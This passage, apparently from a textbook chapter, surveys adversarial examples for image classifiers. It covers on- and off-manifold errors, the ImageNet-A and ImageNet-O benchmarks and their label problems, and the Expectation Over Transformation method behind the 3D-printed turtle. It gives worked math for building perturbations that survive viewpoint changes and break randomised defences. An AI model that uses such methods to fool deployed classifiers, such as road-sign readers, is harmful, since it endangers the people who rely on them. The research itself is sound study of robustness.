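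Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors, the kind that test error measures. In support of this, training on such examples reduced test error, especially when there were few training images. The result suggests that, for finding failures in ordinary use, changing the conditions under which an image arises is more useful than changing its pixels.

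The evidence is weaker for real images. For handwriting, clothing and faces, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold with generative networks, which learn to produce new images like those in a dataset. The attacks made sensible changes to handwriting and clothing, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, but most of the faces they produced were not very realistic.

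### An experiment with curves

Kindermans and Staats went further with their crossing and non-crossing curves. Their program uses random numbers, called latent variables, to trace a curve through 100 points and paints it onto an image of 60 by 60 pixels. A geometry package checks whether the line through the points crosses itself, so every image the program can draw has a correct label without anyone labeling it by hand. The 100 points have 200 coordinates, so the manifold of these images has at most 200 dimensions, within a pixel space of 3,600.

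The supply of labelled images is effectively unlimited. Kindermans and Staats trained a standard network on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet's training set, without repeating any. The same network's accuracy rose from 89.35% with about 33,000 images to 97.95% with about two million and 98.75% with all 66 million.

They could also measure how difficult each image was without asking people or relying on the network under test. They gradually changed a curve's latent variables and recomputed the correct label each time. They used the smallest change that turned a crossing curve into a non-crossing one, or the reverse, to estimate the curve's distance from the true class boundary. They chose the direction of the change using a different network, trained on the other kind of curve, so that the tested network's mistakes would not distort the estimate. The method can overestimate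 the distance because a shorter route may exist.

About 53% of the network's ordinary errors lay within the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of all samples. In many of the misread images, the crossing is also hard for a person to spot. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable, meaning that the input is objectively difficult because it lies close to the true boundary between the classes. An inexcusable error is a mistake on an input whose correct label is obvious, such as a curve with one big loop.

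A theorem in Hornischer (2026), *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, helps explain why excusable errors are so hard to avoid. Suppose one can turn any realistic image into any other by small steps, with every image along the way realistic, as when one pulls a loop in one of the curves tight until the crossing disappears. Suppose also that a classifier never changes its answer within some fixed distance of a realistic image. If each step is shorter than that distance, each image gets the same answer as the one before it, so the classifier gives every realistic image the same answer. A useful classifier therefore has to change its answer somewhere along the way, and an imperfect one will change it slightly too early or too late.

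When Kindermans and Staats attacked the pixels instead, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The images that now fooled the network were about as far from the true boundary as curves in general. The attack worked on almost any curve, including easy ones, so many of these errors were not due to the curve being hard to classify.

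They then attacked the latent variables, so every image remained one the program could have drawn, and recomputed the correct label after each attack. Even the strongest of these attacks left accuracy at 94.8%. Larger changes did not help the attacker, because they often changed the correct label as well or made the curve easier to classify. The remaining misclassified curves were closer to the boundary than typical curves, though not as close as those the network ordinarily misclassified.

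Comparing 12.86% with 94.8% needs some care, because a change of a given size in the latent variables is not equivalent to a change of that size in the pixels. But Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of latent change, the largest 256 times the smallest, so it's unlikely that the attack did so poorly merely because they chose the wrong size.

Finally, Kindermans and Staats enlarged the manifold instead of restricting the attacker. They trained the network on images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, far more than the attacker's 0.15, so the attacked images now lay well inside the region the training data covered. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were again close to the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats calculate that going off the manifold accounts for 92% of the successful attacks.

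This last figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because training with noise does more than bring the altered images into the training distribution. It also teaches the network to ignore small changes to pixels in general. Either effect could have produced the improvement, and the experiment does not separate them. The latent attack is better evidence that, on this task, most blatant errors lie off the manifold, because it leaves the network alone and changes only where the attacker may search.

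### Limits of the off-manifold view

If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, a defender should be able to detect them or move them back onto it. Meng built MagNet on this idea, using autoencoders, which are networks that learn to copy their input through a simpler internal description. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images should copy those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor copy serves as a warning. If the input is only slightly off the manifold, the copy should be a nearby ordinary image, and the classifier labels the copy instead. Attackers who knew the details of the autoencoder defeated the defense completely. When MagNet instead picked one of several autoencoders at random for each use, attackers could not know which one to target, and accuracy rose back to 80%.

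Attackers also broke two other defences of this kind, both based on generative models. Kindermans and Staats blame the difficulty of learning a good manifold, not the idea itself. They may be right, since the idea held up well on curves whose manifold they knew exactly. But the same explanation could be given for any defence that fails on photographs, so such failures are weak evidence against the off-manifold view, and only a defence that worked would be informative.

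Noise training was also less effective when Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels. The network's accuracy on ordinary images rose to 99.59%, and the strongest latent attack now reduced it only to 98.62%. But without noise training, pixel attacks did more damage than at the lower resolution. With noise training, accuracy was still 96.50% against a change of length 0.15. However, the image now has four times as many pixels, so the same change per pixel has a length of 0.30. Against a change of that length, accuracy was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% at the lower resolution.

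Kindermans and Staats expect that classifiers would still suffer from adversarial examples even with a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet. Their explanation is that the volume around the data manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so covering it takes ever more data. The space also has many dimensions, since a photograph from an ordinary phone has millions of pixels. They do expect that training with noise would help somewhat more with such a dataset than it does now.

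Some blatant errors remained in every version of the experiment, on curves relatively far from the true boundary. Even after noise training, attacks on the pixels did much more damage than random noise of the same length. A theorem about noise partly explains this difference. A classifier can therefore be wrong even on inputs from a region that the training data cover.

The curves also lack much of what makes photographs difficult, such as backgrounds, weather and objects that usually appear together. An image of a curve is hard only if the curve nearly crosses itself or barely does. A classifier can misread photographs for other reasons. Misreading the apple in a mesh bag, for example, was an inexcusable error on the manifold. The curves are therefore not evidence that the ordinary errors of a deployed image classifier are mostly excusable.

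### Photographs since 2025

The most direct recent evidence about photographs comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started with images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. Then they measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

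(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the images in one direction. If the images vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 100.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 3,072 numbers per image, the real photographs of a class had a ratio of about 10, while the images that a standard network confidently assigned to the class had a ratio of about 3,060. For a network trained on ImageNet, the ratios were roughly 20 and over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and found that a string of random letters matched as large a region as "a photo of a bedroom". The pictures in both regions looked like noise.

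These numbers make the off-manifold explanation more plausible for photographs. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, there should be one close to any photograph of a dog. Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The networks that resisted attacks better did have smaller regions, which also lay further from random starting images. Even the most resistant networks had a ratio of about 250, 25 times that of real photographs. A few of the images sampled from the smallest regions were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

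But the gap in dimensions is probably smaller than it looks. Every search began from random noise, which varies in all directions, and stopped as soon as the network was confident enough. If it stopped early, the images would have kept most of the noise's variety. The participation ratio can also be low for images that vary in many directions. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1, the ratio is only about 4. The gap is still big on a second measure without this weakness, which gave about 20 for the real CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the network's region. Neither measure shows whether a camera could have taken a particular altered photograph.

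*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) starts from the off-manifold view. It argues that many altered images fail to transfer between models because part of the change leaves the manifold and exploits quirks of one model, and it proposes an attack that suppresses this part. Since nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, the attack uses operations such as resizing the image or reducing the number of colour levels. These are crude substitutes, so the attack's success would not tell us much about the manifold itself.

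A more ambitious approach is to steer a modern image generator towards new pictures that the classifier gets wrong. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a generator towards places where two classes meet, and finds that the pictures there contain more contextual cues from the wrong class. It links this to the common belief that classifiers make natural errors when they rely on misleading context instead of the object. If so, many ordinary errors on photographs would be inexcusable, since a person can usually name an object in an unexpected setting.

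However, generated pictures may not lie on the manifold either. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (2025) assumes that they lie slightly off it, and uses even a small discrepancy to tell them from real photographs. A classifier might respond to the same discrepancy, so a generated picture might fool it when a real photograph of the same scene would not. A tester can check by taking that photograph.

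## Natural adversarial examples

An unaltered photograph that a tester picks because a classifier misreads it is called a natural adversarial example. The term first meant something narrower.

### Errors that a tiny change would correct

Most attacks spoil a correct answer. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether an equally small change could repair a wrong one. They defined a natural adversarial image as a real image x with correct label y for which

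f(x) ≠ y, but f(x + η) = y for some change η that people cannot see.

Rozsa and colleagues trained 40 networks on a public dataset of about 200,000 face photographs. Each network detected one attribute, such as wavy hair or a necklace. Nearly 73% of the training images that the networks misclassified were natural adversarial examples. Many of these stayed misclassified after further training, which surprised the researchers because correcting them should have taken only a small adjustment to the network.

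With only two possible answers, such an image lies just on the wrong side of the network's boundary. Some of these errors may have been excusable, since "big nose" and "young" were among the easiest attributes to flip and both are matters of degree. The definition may also exclude very little. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues worked on every image they tried, and if it can also push a misclassified image to its correct label, nearly every error of an undefended image network meets the definition.

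The term also has other meanings. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) applies it to realistic inputs that a program generates. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) applies it to every realistic image that a classifier gets wrong, whether or not anyone looked for it. The meaning that involves selection comes from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, who published two collections of such images in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019).

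### Filtering photographs for ImageNet-A

The better-known collection, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues built it by adversarial filtration, which means taking a large pool of labelled images and deleting those that a fixed model classifies correctly. Their fixed model was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers that was in wide use at the time. They went through five steps:

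1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a gross error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is gross, but mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is not.
2. They downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users label their own pictures. For dragonflies, this gave 81,413 images.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image. They deleted the image if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 dragonflies.
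4. They kept at most 15 images of each confusion, because a few confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than the rest. This left 1,452 dragonflies.
5. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out images that were clear and showed only one of the classes. They chose 80 dragonflies and could have found hundreds more.

ImageNet-A was selected so that the two filtering networks misclassify every image, so their score on it is uninformative. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network not used in the selection, classified 2.16% of the images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. If DenseNet's errors were unrelated to ResNet's, it should have scored about 90% on ImageNet-A too.

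This result could mean that the networks share weaknesses, as Hendrycks and colleagues conclude. The photographs could also just be hard for anyone, but that doesn't fit well with the graduate students' accuracy, which the team estimates at about 90%.

All these networks were trained on ImageNet, so their weaknesses might come from the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several changes. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.17%, and one first trained to recognise scenes from a different dataset scored 1.56%. Training on four-fifths of ImageNet-A left accuracy on the remaining fifth below 2%. Using about ten times as much labelled data raised the score to 11.41%. DeiT-base, a transformer, which uses no convolutions, reached 28.2%, though heavy augmentation of its training images may explain part of the improvement.

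Models also make many of the same errors on ordinary photographs. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites a finding that the errors of independently trained models overlap more than their accuracy alone would predict. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an analysis showing that the mistakes of more accurate models are typically a subset of those of less accurate ones. AlexNet's accuracy of only 1.77% on ImageNet-A is therefore unsurprising, since it is a much older and weaker network. ResNet-152's accuracy of only 6.05% is stronger evidence of shared errors, because it is a larger and more accurate relative of ResNet-50.

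After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described some recurring failures. Networks predicted "shovel" for images of snow and "hummingbird" for images of hummingbird feeders, even when the shovel or the bird was missing. They misclassified tricycles as bicycles and digital clocks as keyboards, and labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These are impressions rather than counts, but they are specific enough to test on another model, for instance by photographing snow without a shovel.

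### Objects that belong to no class

The second collection, ImageNet-O, tests how a classifier handles objects that none of its labels describe. One image shows a T. rex, for which the nearest label is "triceratops". Since no label is correct, the classifier fails when it assigns one with high confidence, much like Meng's digit classifier when it is given a picture of a tiger.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from a larger version of ImageNet. They removed everything belonging to the 1,000 standard classes, kept the images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes, and picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. For ImageNet-A, they had instead kept images for which the classifier had low confidence in the correct class.

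Accuracy can't be measured on objects outside the classifier's known classes, so the test mixes these images with about five times as many ordinary ones and ranks them from lowest confidence to highest. A good classifier would put the unknown objects first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is computed by taking the share of unknown objects among the images ranked up to each unknown object, then averaging those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100% and a random one about 16.7%. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, so its confidence did not help identify the unknown objects, and DeiT-base reached only 24.8%.

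A deployed camera will meet objects that are not among its classifier's classes. ImageNet-O tests how models handle such objects, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the benchmark becomes trivial for models that have trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

### One old model

ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is partly a record of one network's failures and is unfair for ranking classifiers. If two classifiers each misclassify 10% of photographs, but never the same ones, the first would score 0% and the second 100% on a test set of the first one's errors, even though they are equally accurate overall.

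A low score from a model that was not used for the filtering shows that it shares the old model's errors. A high score is ambiguous, since the model may be better or may just fail on other images. Nearly all the results from the first few years were low, so the objection does little to weaken the original conclusion. It matters more for the high scores of recent models.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

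Filtering also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose users had mislabelled 1% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures, or about 814. A network's predictions would differ from nearly all the false labels, so nearly all of these pictures would pass the filter and make up about 9% of the 8,925 that remained. The graduate students' final check was meant to remove them.

Some unsuitable images remained in ImageNet-A. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had volunteers check every image. They dropped 127 that contained several kinds of object or that the volunteers couldn't recognise even when told the label. One image labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it, and the "cucumber" slices in some others were eyeshades.

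Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, put the number of mislabelled images at 433 or more. They used two recent models that tend to make different errors: GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that accepts pictures, and SigLIP2-g, which matches pictures with text. The two agreed on 3,541 of the ImageNet-A images, and in 14.80% of these cases they contradicted the official label. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, with carefully corrected labels, their joint answer was wrong only 2.57% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to bad labels:

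(0.1480 − 0.0257) × 3,541 ≈ 433.

They call this a lower bound, but that assumes the two models are no more likely to agree on a wrong answer here than on ordinary photographs. This assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its creators selected images that mislead models. The true number could therefore be lower than 433. It could also be higher, because the estimate counts no label errors among the 3,959 images on which the two models disagreed.

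Even 433 bad labels would be only 5.8% of the set, too few to explain why DenseNet-121 failed on 98% of it. But with that many bad labels, a perfect classifier would score at most about 94%.

### Backgrounds

ImageNet-A images tend to show a small object in a cluttered scene and an odd setting, such as a stingray on a shore. Li and colleagues suspected that the networks often relied on parts of the image other than the object. They mapped the regions that most influenced a network's answer in 100 of the images. In about 70% of the misclassified ones, those regions did not overlap the object.

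Li and colleagues then had volunteers crop the photographs to the object, which raised the original ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarges the object. When they kept its size about the same, the network's accuracy was 16.94%, so removing the background seemed to account for most of the gain.

Part of that gain might be spurious, because the set consists of images that this network misclassified, so almost any change to them could only help. But networks that were not used to filter the images gained about as much. ResNeXt-101, for example, rose from 5.85% to 34.80%, and SE-ResNeXt-101 from 14.17% to 38.03%. The effect of cropping is therefore mostly real, although nobody tested the effects of background and object size separately for these networks.

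These networks still misclassified most of the cropped images. To study those failures, Li and colleagues made a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which objects fill a normal share of the picture. The best classifier they tried got 49.57% right. Two people who had passed a qualifying test did much better, getting 79.5% and 76.7% right on a sample of 600 images, though both failed on the same 47.

Whether an error caused by the background should count against a classifier depends partly on how the classifier is used. Li and colleagues say that an ideal classifier would tolerate small objects and unusual settings, but they point out that many systems locate an object before classifying it. Clutter is less of a problem for a road-sign reader that receives neatly cropped signs. An app that labels whole photographs lacks that first step, and its user gets a wrong answer whatever the cause. The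 finding about backgrounds mostly changes the explanation for such errors, and therefore how to fix them.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The scores of 2% are now history. *DINOv2* (2023) reports 63.8% for OpenCLIP, a model that learned from two billion captioned pictures. Later image models have gone much further, as *DINOv3* (2025) and *Perception Encoder* (2025) show:

| Model | How it classified | ImageNet-A accuracy | Reported by |
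|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | Trained on ImageNet | 2.17% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base | Trained on ImageNet | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP | Linear classifier on fixed features | 63.8% | *DINOv2* |
| DINOv3 | Linear classifier on fixed features | 86.9% | *DINOv3* |
| SigLIP2-g | Matching pictures to class names | 90.5% | *Perception Encoder* |
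| PEcore G | Matching pictures to class names | 92.6% | *Perception Encoder* |

Differences of a few points mean little because scores depend on the testing method. With a linear classifier, the SigLIP 2 model scores 84.6% and the PEcore model scores 89.0%.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought better architectures were more promising than more data. Data seems to have mattered more than they expected, since PEcore learned from 5.4 billion pictures paired with text. Model size mattered too. The smallest PEcore model, trained on the same pictures, scores 62.4% on ImageNet-A, 30 points below the largest, but trails it by only 7 points on ordinary ImageNet. The largest model also takes in four times as many pixels, which presumably helps with small objects.

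Some of the progress on ImageNet-A may be due to memorization. Li and colleagues warned that images scraped from the web may come from the same sources as those in ImageNet-A, which were collected from public sites. A model trained on billions of scraped images could have seen some of the test photographs.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP given extra training to resist small pixel changes. They averaged 34% accuracy on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP, though they did about as well on standard ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen a similar drop in a ResNet-50, from 2.17% to 1.68%.

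PEcore's 7.4% error rate amounts to about 555 images. If the estimate of 433 bad labels is roughly right, most of these errors could be due to wrong labels. This would fit with findings on ordinary ImageNet. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* recounts how a panel of experts reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by two leading models. In 298 cases the model was right, the image was ambiguous, or the label was at fault. The other 378 were real mistakes, so correcting the labels might not eliminate all of PEcore's errors.

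ImageNet-A is also harder for some recent models than for others. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer on 47% of its images, compared with 68% on ImageNet-V2, a set that imitates the original ImageNet. When they disagree, at least one answer normally contradicts the label. Clutter may explain some of the disagreement, because a model can name something that is in the picture but isn't the labelled object.

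### From a filtered set to a failure rate

None of these scores is an estimate of how often a classifier fails in use. Let R be the old model that did the filtering and M a new one. The error rate of M in deployment is

P(M wrong) = P(R wrong) · P(M wrong | R wrong) + P(R right) · P(M wrong | R right).

ImageNet-A gives information only about P(M wrong | R wrong). Suppose that R errs on 10% of the inputs in use, and that M gets 90% of ImageNet-A right. Even if the set were a fair sample of R's errors, this would show only that both models are wrong on about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of inputs. If M also errs on 5% of the inputs that R gets right, its overall error rate is 5.5%, but its ImageNet-A score doesn't measure those additional errors.

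The set is also not a representative sample of R's errors. The limit of 15 images per confusion adds variety, which helps in finding different kinds of weakness, but it hides which confusions are most common. The final check by hand removes unclear photographs, including many that a real camera would take. It would probably have excluded the overexposed right-of-way sign.

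## Adversarial examples that survive changes of viewpoint and lighting

Each photograph in ImageNet-A shows its object from one position, and a classifier that gets it wrong might classify the object correctly from a slightly different one. Early experiments suggested that a change of position usually corrects the errors caused by altered pixels. Some researchers inferred that images with altered pixels posed little danger to self-driving cars. Research responding to this claim produced a method that attackers still use.

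### Images that stop working after a small zoom

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, altered ImageNet photographs by roughly the smallest amount that made a network fail. They then cropped each picture to its object and resized the crop to fit the network's input. AlexNet's top five predictions included the right label for 78.4% of the original photographs. The alterations cut this to 0.5%, and cropping brought it back to 78.0%.

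Their explanation relies on networks being nearly linear close to a photograph x. The score for the right label is then roughly w · x, where w is a list of weights, and a perturbation δ changes it by w · δ. Cropping and resizing is a linear operation C, so these terms become w · C(x) and w · C(δ). The network has trained on objects of many sizes and in many positions, so w · C(x) stays about the same as w · x. But a perturbation looks nothing like an object, so this training does nothing to preserve its effect.

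The recovery is so complete partly because the smallest perturbation that fools a network only just changes its answer. The perturbation had to be about five to eight times as large to fool a network again after cropping. Luo and colleagues also built perturbations for one particular crop, which fooled the network on that crop but mostly failed when the crop was shifted a little.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tried the same thing with printed stop signs. They attacked YOLO, an object detector, which finds the objects in a scene and puts a labelled box around each. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. With one of their attacks, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres the alterations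 hardly mattered, and YOLO found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones.

Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it classified a sign as a sports ball, but only for two frames. They reasoned that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames, and concluded that people might not need to worry about such attacks in many real situations.

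Lu and colleagues' evidence was too weak to support their conclusion. From 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. One set of signs, altered to fool a separate road-sign classifier, also reduced detection more from further away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found 7% of them, compared with 30% of the unaltered prints. Nobody had designed any of these signs to fool a detector across different distances. Lu and colleagues recognised this gap and asked whether anyone could make an image that fools a network under most viewing conditions.

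Athalye (2017) replied about a week later in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. The classifier InceptionV3 mistook an altered picture of a tabby cat for a desktop computer, but zooming by a factor of 1.002 restored the right answer. Athalye then presented altered cat pictures that still fooled InceptionV3 under random zooms, shifts and rotations.

### Expectation Over Transformation

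In an ordinary targeted attack on an image x, with target label ŷ, the task is to

maximise log P(ŷ | x′) over x′ with d(x′, x) ≤ ε,

where P(ŷ | x′) is the classifier's probability for the target label and d is some measure of distance. Nothing in this objective concerns other views of the picture, so the solution can depend on the exact position of every pixel.

Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the single image with an average. Let t be a transformation, such as a rotation by ten degrees with slight dimming, and let T be a distribution from which a program can draw such transformations at random. The classifier receives t(x′) instead of x′, so the attacker should maximise

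E[log P(ŷ | t(x′))], for t drawn from T.

This method is called Expectation Over Transformation, or EOT. The logarithm heavily penalizes any view in which the target label is unlikely. A view in which the label has a probability of 0.001 adds −6.9 to the sum being averaged, while raising the probability in another view from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.1.

The limit on the size of the change needs adjusting too. For a flat picture, one can still compare x′ with x pixel by pixel. But for a solid object such as a model turtle, x is a texture, a flat map of colours that wraps around the model, and nobody looks at the map itself. A big change on the turtle's belly may rarely come into view, while a small one on its head would appear in many pictures. In the published version of the paper, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore limited the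 expected perceived distance:

E[d(t(x′), t(x))] ≤ ε, for t drawn from T.

This is the average difference between a picture of the altered object and a picture of the original from the same position in the same light. It's awkward to enforce exactly, because it depends on every view at once. Athalye and colleagues instead subtracted the distance as a penalty:

maximise E[log P(ŷ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], for t drawn from T.

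A larger λ makes the change subtler but the attack less effective. The attack measures the distance d in a colour space where equal steps look about equally large to people.

There are infinitely many views, so no program can compute the average exactly. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and a program can estimate that from a sample:

1. Draw a handful of transformations from T.
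2. Apply each one to the current x′, and compute how the expression in brackets would respond to a small change in each part of x′.
3. Average these gradients and move x′ a small step in the resulting direction.
4. Clip x′ to legal colour values, then start again with new transformations.

Drawing new transformations each time matters a good deal. Athalye and Sutskever tried three attacks on the cat, each meant to work at every zoom from 1 to 5. The standard attack worked only at a zoom of 1. The attack averaged over five fixed zooms (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) worked at those zooms but failed between them. The attack that drew random zooms each time worked over the whole range.

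### A disc in two positions

A disc with three painted sectors is enough to see why an attack on one view can fail on average. The sectors have grey levels x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1, and a camera records one pixel for each. A linear classifier computes

g(p) = 2p₁ − 6p₂ + 5p₃ − 0.75

from the pixels, and answers "rifle" if the result is positive and "turtle" otherwise. When the disc is upright, the pixels are (x₁, x₂, x₃). After a third of a turn they are (x₃, x₁, x₂). The two positions are equally likely. A disc painted 0.5 all over scores −0.25 in both, so the classifier answers "turtle".

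Suppose the attacker wants "rifle" and may change each sector by at most 0.1. For the upright disc alone, the best choice is (0.6, 0.4, 0.6), which scores 1.2 − 2.4 + 3.0 − 0.75 = 1.05. But after the turn, the camera records (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), and the score is 1.2 − 3.6 + 2.0 − 0.75 = −1.15, which favors "turtle" more strongly than the unaltered disc's score did. The average score over the two orientations is −0.05.

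To keep the arithmetic simple, let the attacker maximise the average score instead of the average log probability. Written in terms of the sectors, the average is

−2x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3.5x₃ − 0.75,

so the first two sectors should go down and the third up. The disc (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) scores 0.65 upright and 0.05 after the turn, and the answer is "rifle" both times. The attacker has given up some of the margin in one position to win the other.

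Fooling the classifier in both positions also requires a larger change. Changing each sector by about 0.02 is enough for the upright position alone, but a single coat of paint that works in both positions needs a change of about 0.044. Athalye and colleagues found the same pattern with real images. An image that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that must also survive shifts and rescaling, and solid objects generally need larger perturbations than flat pictures. For some distributions of transformations, the attack is impossible. If the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, for instance, the original picture has no influence on the classifier's answer.

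### From a texture to a picture

To attack a solid object, a program has to compute how each cell of the texture affects each pixel of the picture. Fix the pose, the camera and the light. Each pixel then shows either the background or a small area of the surface, whose colour is a weighted mix of a few texture cells. The whole picture is therefore

t(x) = Mx + b.

The matrix M has a row for each pixel and a column for each texture cell, and b contains everything that doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background. For the disc after its turn, b is zero and M is

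| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is now easy to get. If p = Mx + b is the picture, then

∇ₓ log P(ŷ | Mx + b) = Mᵀ ∇ₚ log P(ŷ | p).

The classifier gives a gradient for each pixel, and multiplying by Mᵀ passes these gradients to the texture cells that coloured the pixels. The program must recompute M and b for every random pose, because turning the object brings different cells into view.

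Athalye and colleagues call their model of rendering and photography a crude approximation. It does not capture, for example, a lamp's reflection in a glossy shell. For objects they meant to print, they compensated by adding more variety to T. They multiplied the brightness by a factor between 0.5 and 2, shifted the red, green and blue channels separately, and added noise. The colour shifts were important because even good commercial 3D printers reproduced the textures inaccurately.

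### The turtle and the baseball

All the reported attacks were on InceptionV3, with full access to its gradients. Athalye and colleagues measured each example's adversariality, the share of its randomly transformed versions that the classifier gives the target label. The mean was 96.4% for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which were rotated by up to 22.5 degrees either way and randomly changed in size, position, brightness and noise. It was 83.4% for 200 textured objects rendered in simulation at any rotation.

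The classifier correctly labelled only 70.0% of the transformed versions of the original photographs and 68.8% of the views of the original objects. These errors can't account for the high adversariality, because a chance error would rarely match one chosen label out of 1,000. They are still interesting because random sampling revealed them without any attack, though InceptionV3's ordinary error rate and the plain coloured backgrounds of the simulated scenes presumably explain some of them.

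Athalye and colleagues then had two objects 3D-printed, a turtle that was meant to pass for a rifle and a baseball that was meant to pass for an espresso. They photographed each one 100 times:

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

*Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (labsix, 2017) reports that the classifier took the turtle for a rifle "at every viewpoint", which is more than these counts support. It also reports that the classifier consistently recognised a turtle without the altered texture, so the texture must be responsible for the errors.

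When the classifier didn't choose the target label, it often chose a related one. The turtle's next most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". If any wrong label counts as a success, the attack succeeded on 98% of the turtle's photographs and 90% of the baseball's.

The photographs are not a random sample, as Athalye and colleagues point out, because people took them while walking around the objects and moving the objects up and down. The camera distance in T also varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. The turtle is therefore good evidence about angles and lighting but weak evidence about distance, which was the main point of Lu and colleagues' objection. The cat that fooled InceptionV3 at every zoom from 1 to 5 is more direct evidence against that objection.

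Two printed objects that fool one network refute the general claim that a change of viewpoint makes a classifier safe, but they can't show how easily an attacker could fool an unknown model, let alone a commercial product. EOT also weakens the case for protecting a classifier by picking a different crop at test time, a defence suggested by Luo and colleagues' results. An attacker who expects random crops can include them in T, and Athalye and colleagues report that EOT has broken several published defences that randomly transform the input.

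### An error that belongs to an object

An ordinary altered image is one exact array of numbers, which no camera is likely to record. Even an attacker who hangs a print of it on a wall loses control of the pixels. The turtle fools the classifier from almost anywhere around it, so the error belongs to the object more than to any one picture. The chance of an error that involves the turtle is

P(turtle in view) · P(error | turtle in view).

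The classifier mislabelled the turtle in about 98% of the team's photographs. The chance of encountering such a turtle is practically zero until somebody makes one, because no natural or industrial process colours objects by following a classifier's gradient.

This gives limited help in predicting what classifiers will get wrong in ordinary use. Ordinary errors can also persist across images of the same object, as they did with the overexposed right-of-way sign. EOT offers a way to search for such errors by scoring each candidate on its average result over many inputs, much as a search for a failing group of inputs would. It doesn't measure how many objects that cause them already exist.

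The turtle also complicates the view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. If the manifold contains whatever a camera can record, every photograph of the turtle lies on it. One can still say that the processes that normally colour turtles would never produce this one, but that is a claim about which objects exist, and it is much weaker than saying that no camera could take the picture.

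### The argument over stop signs

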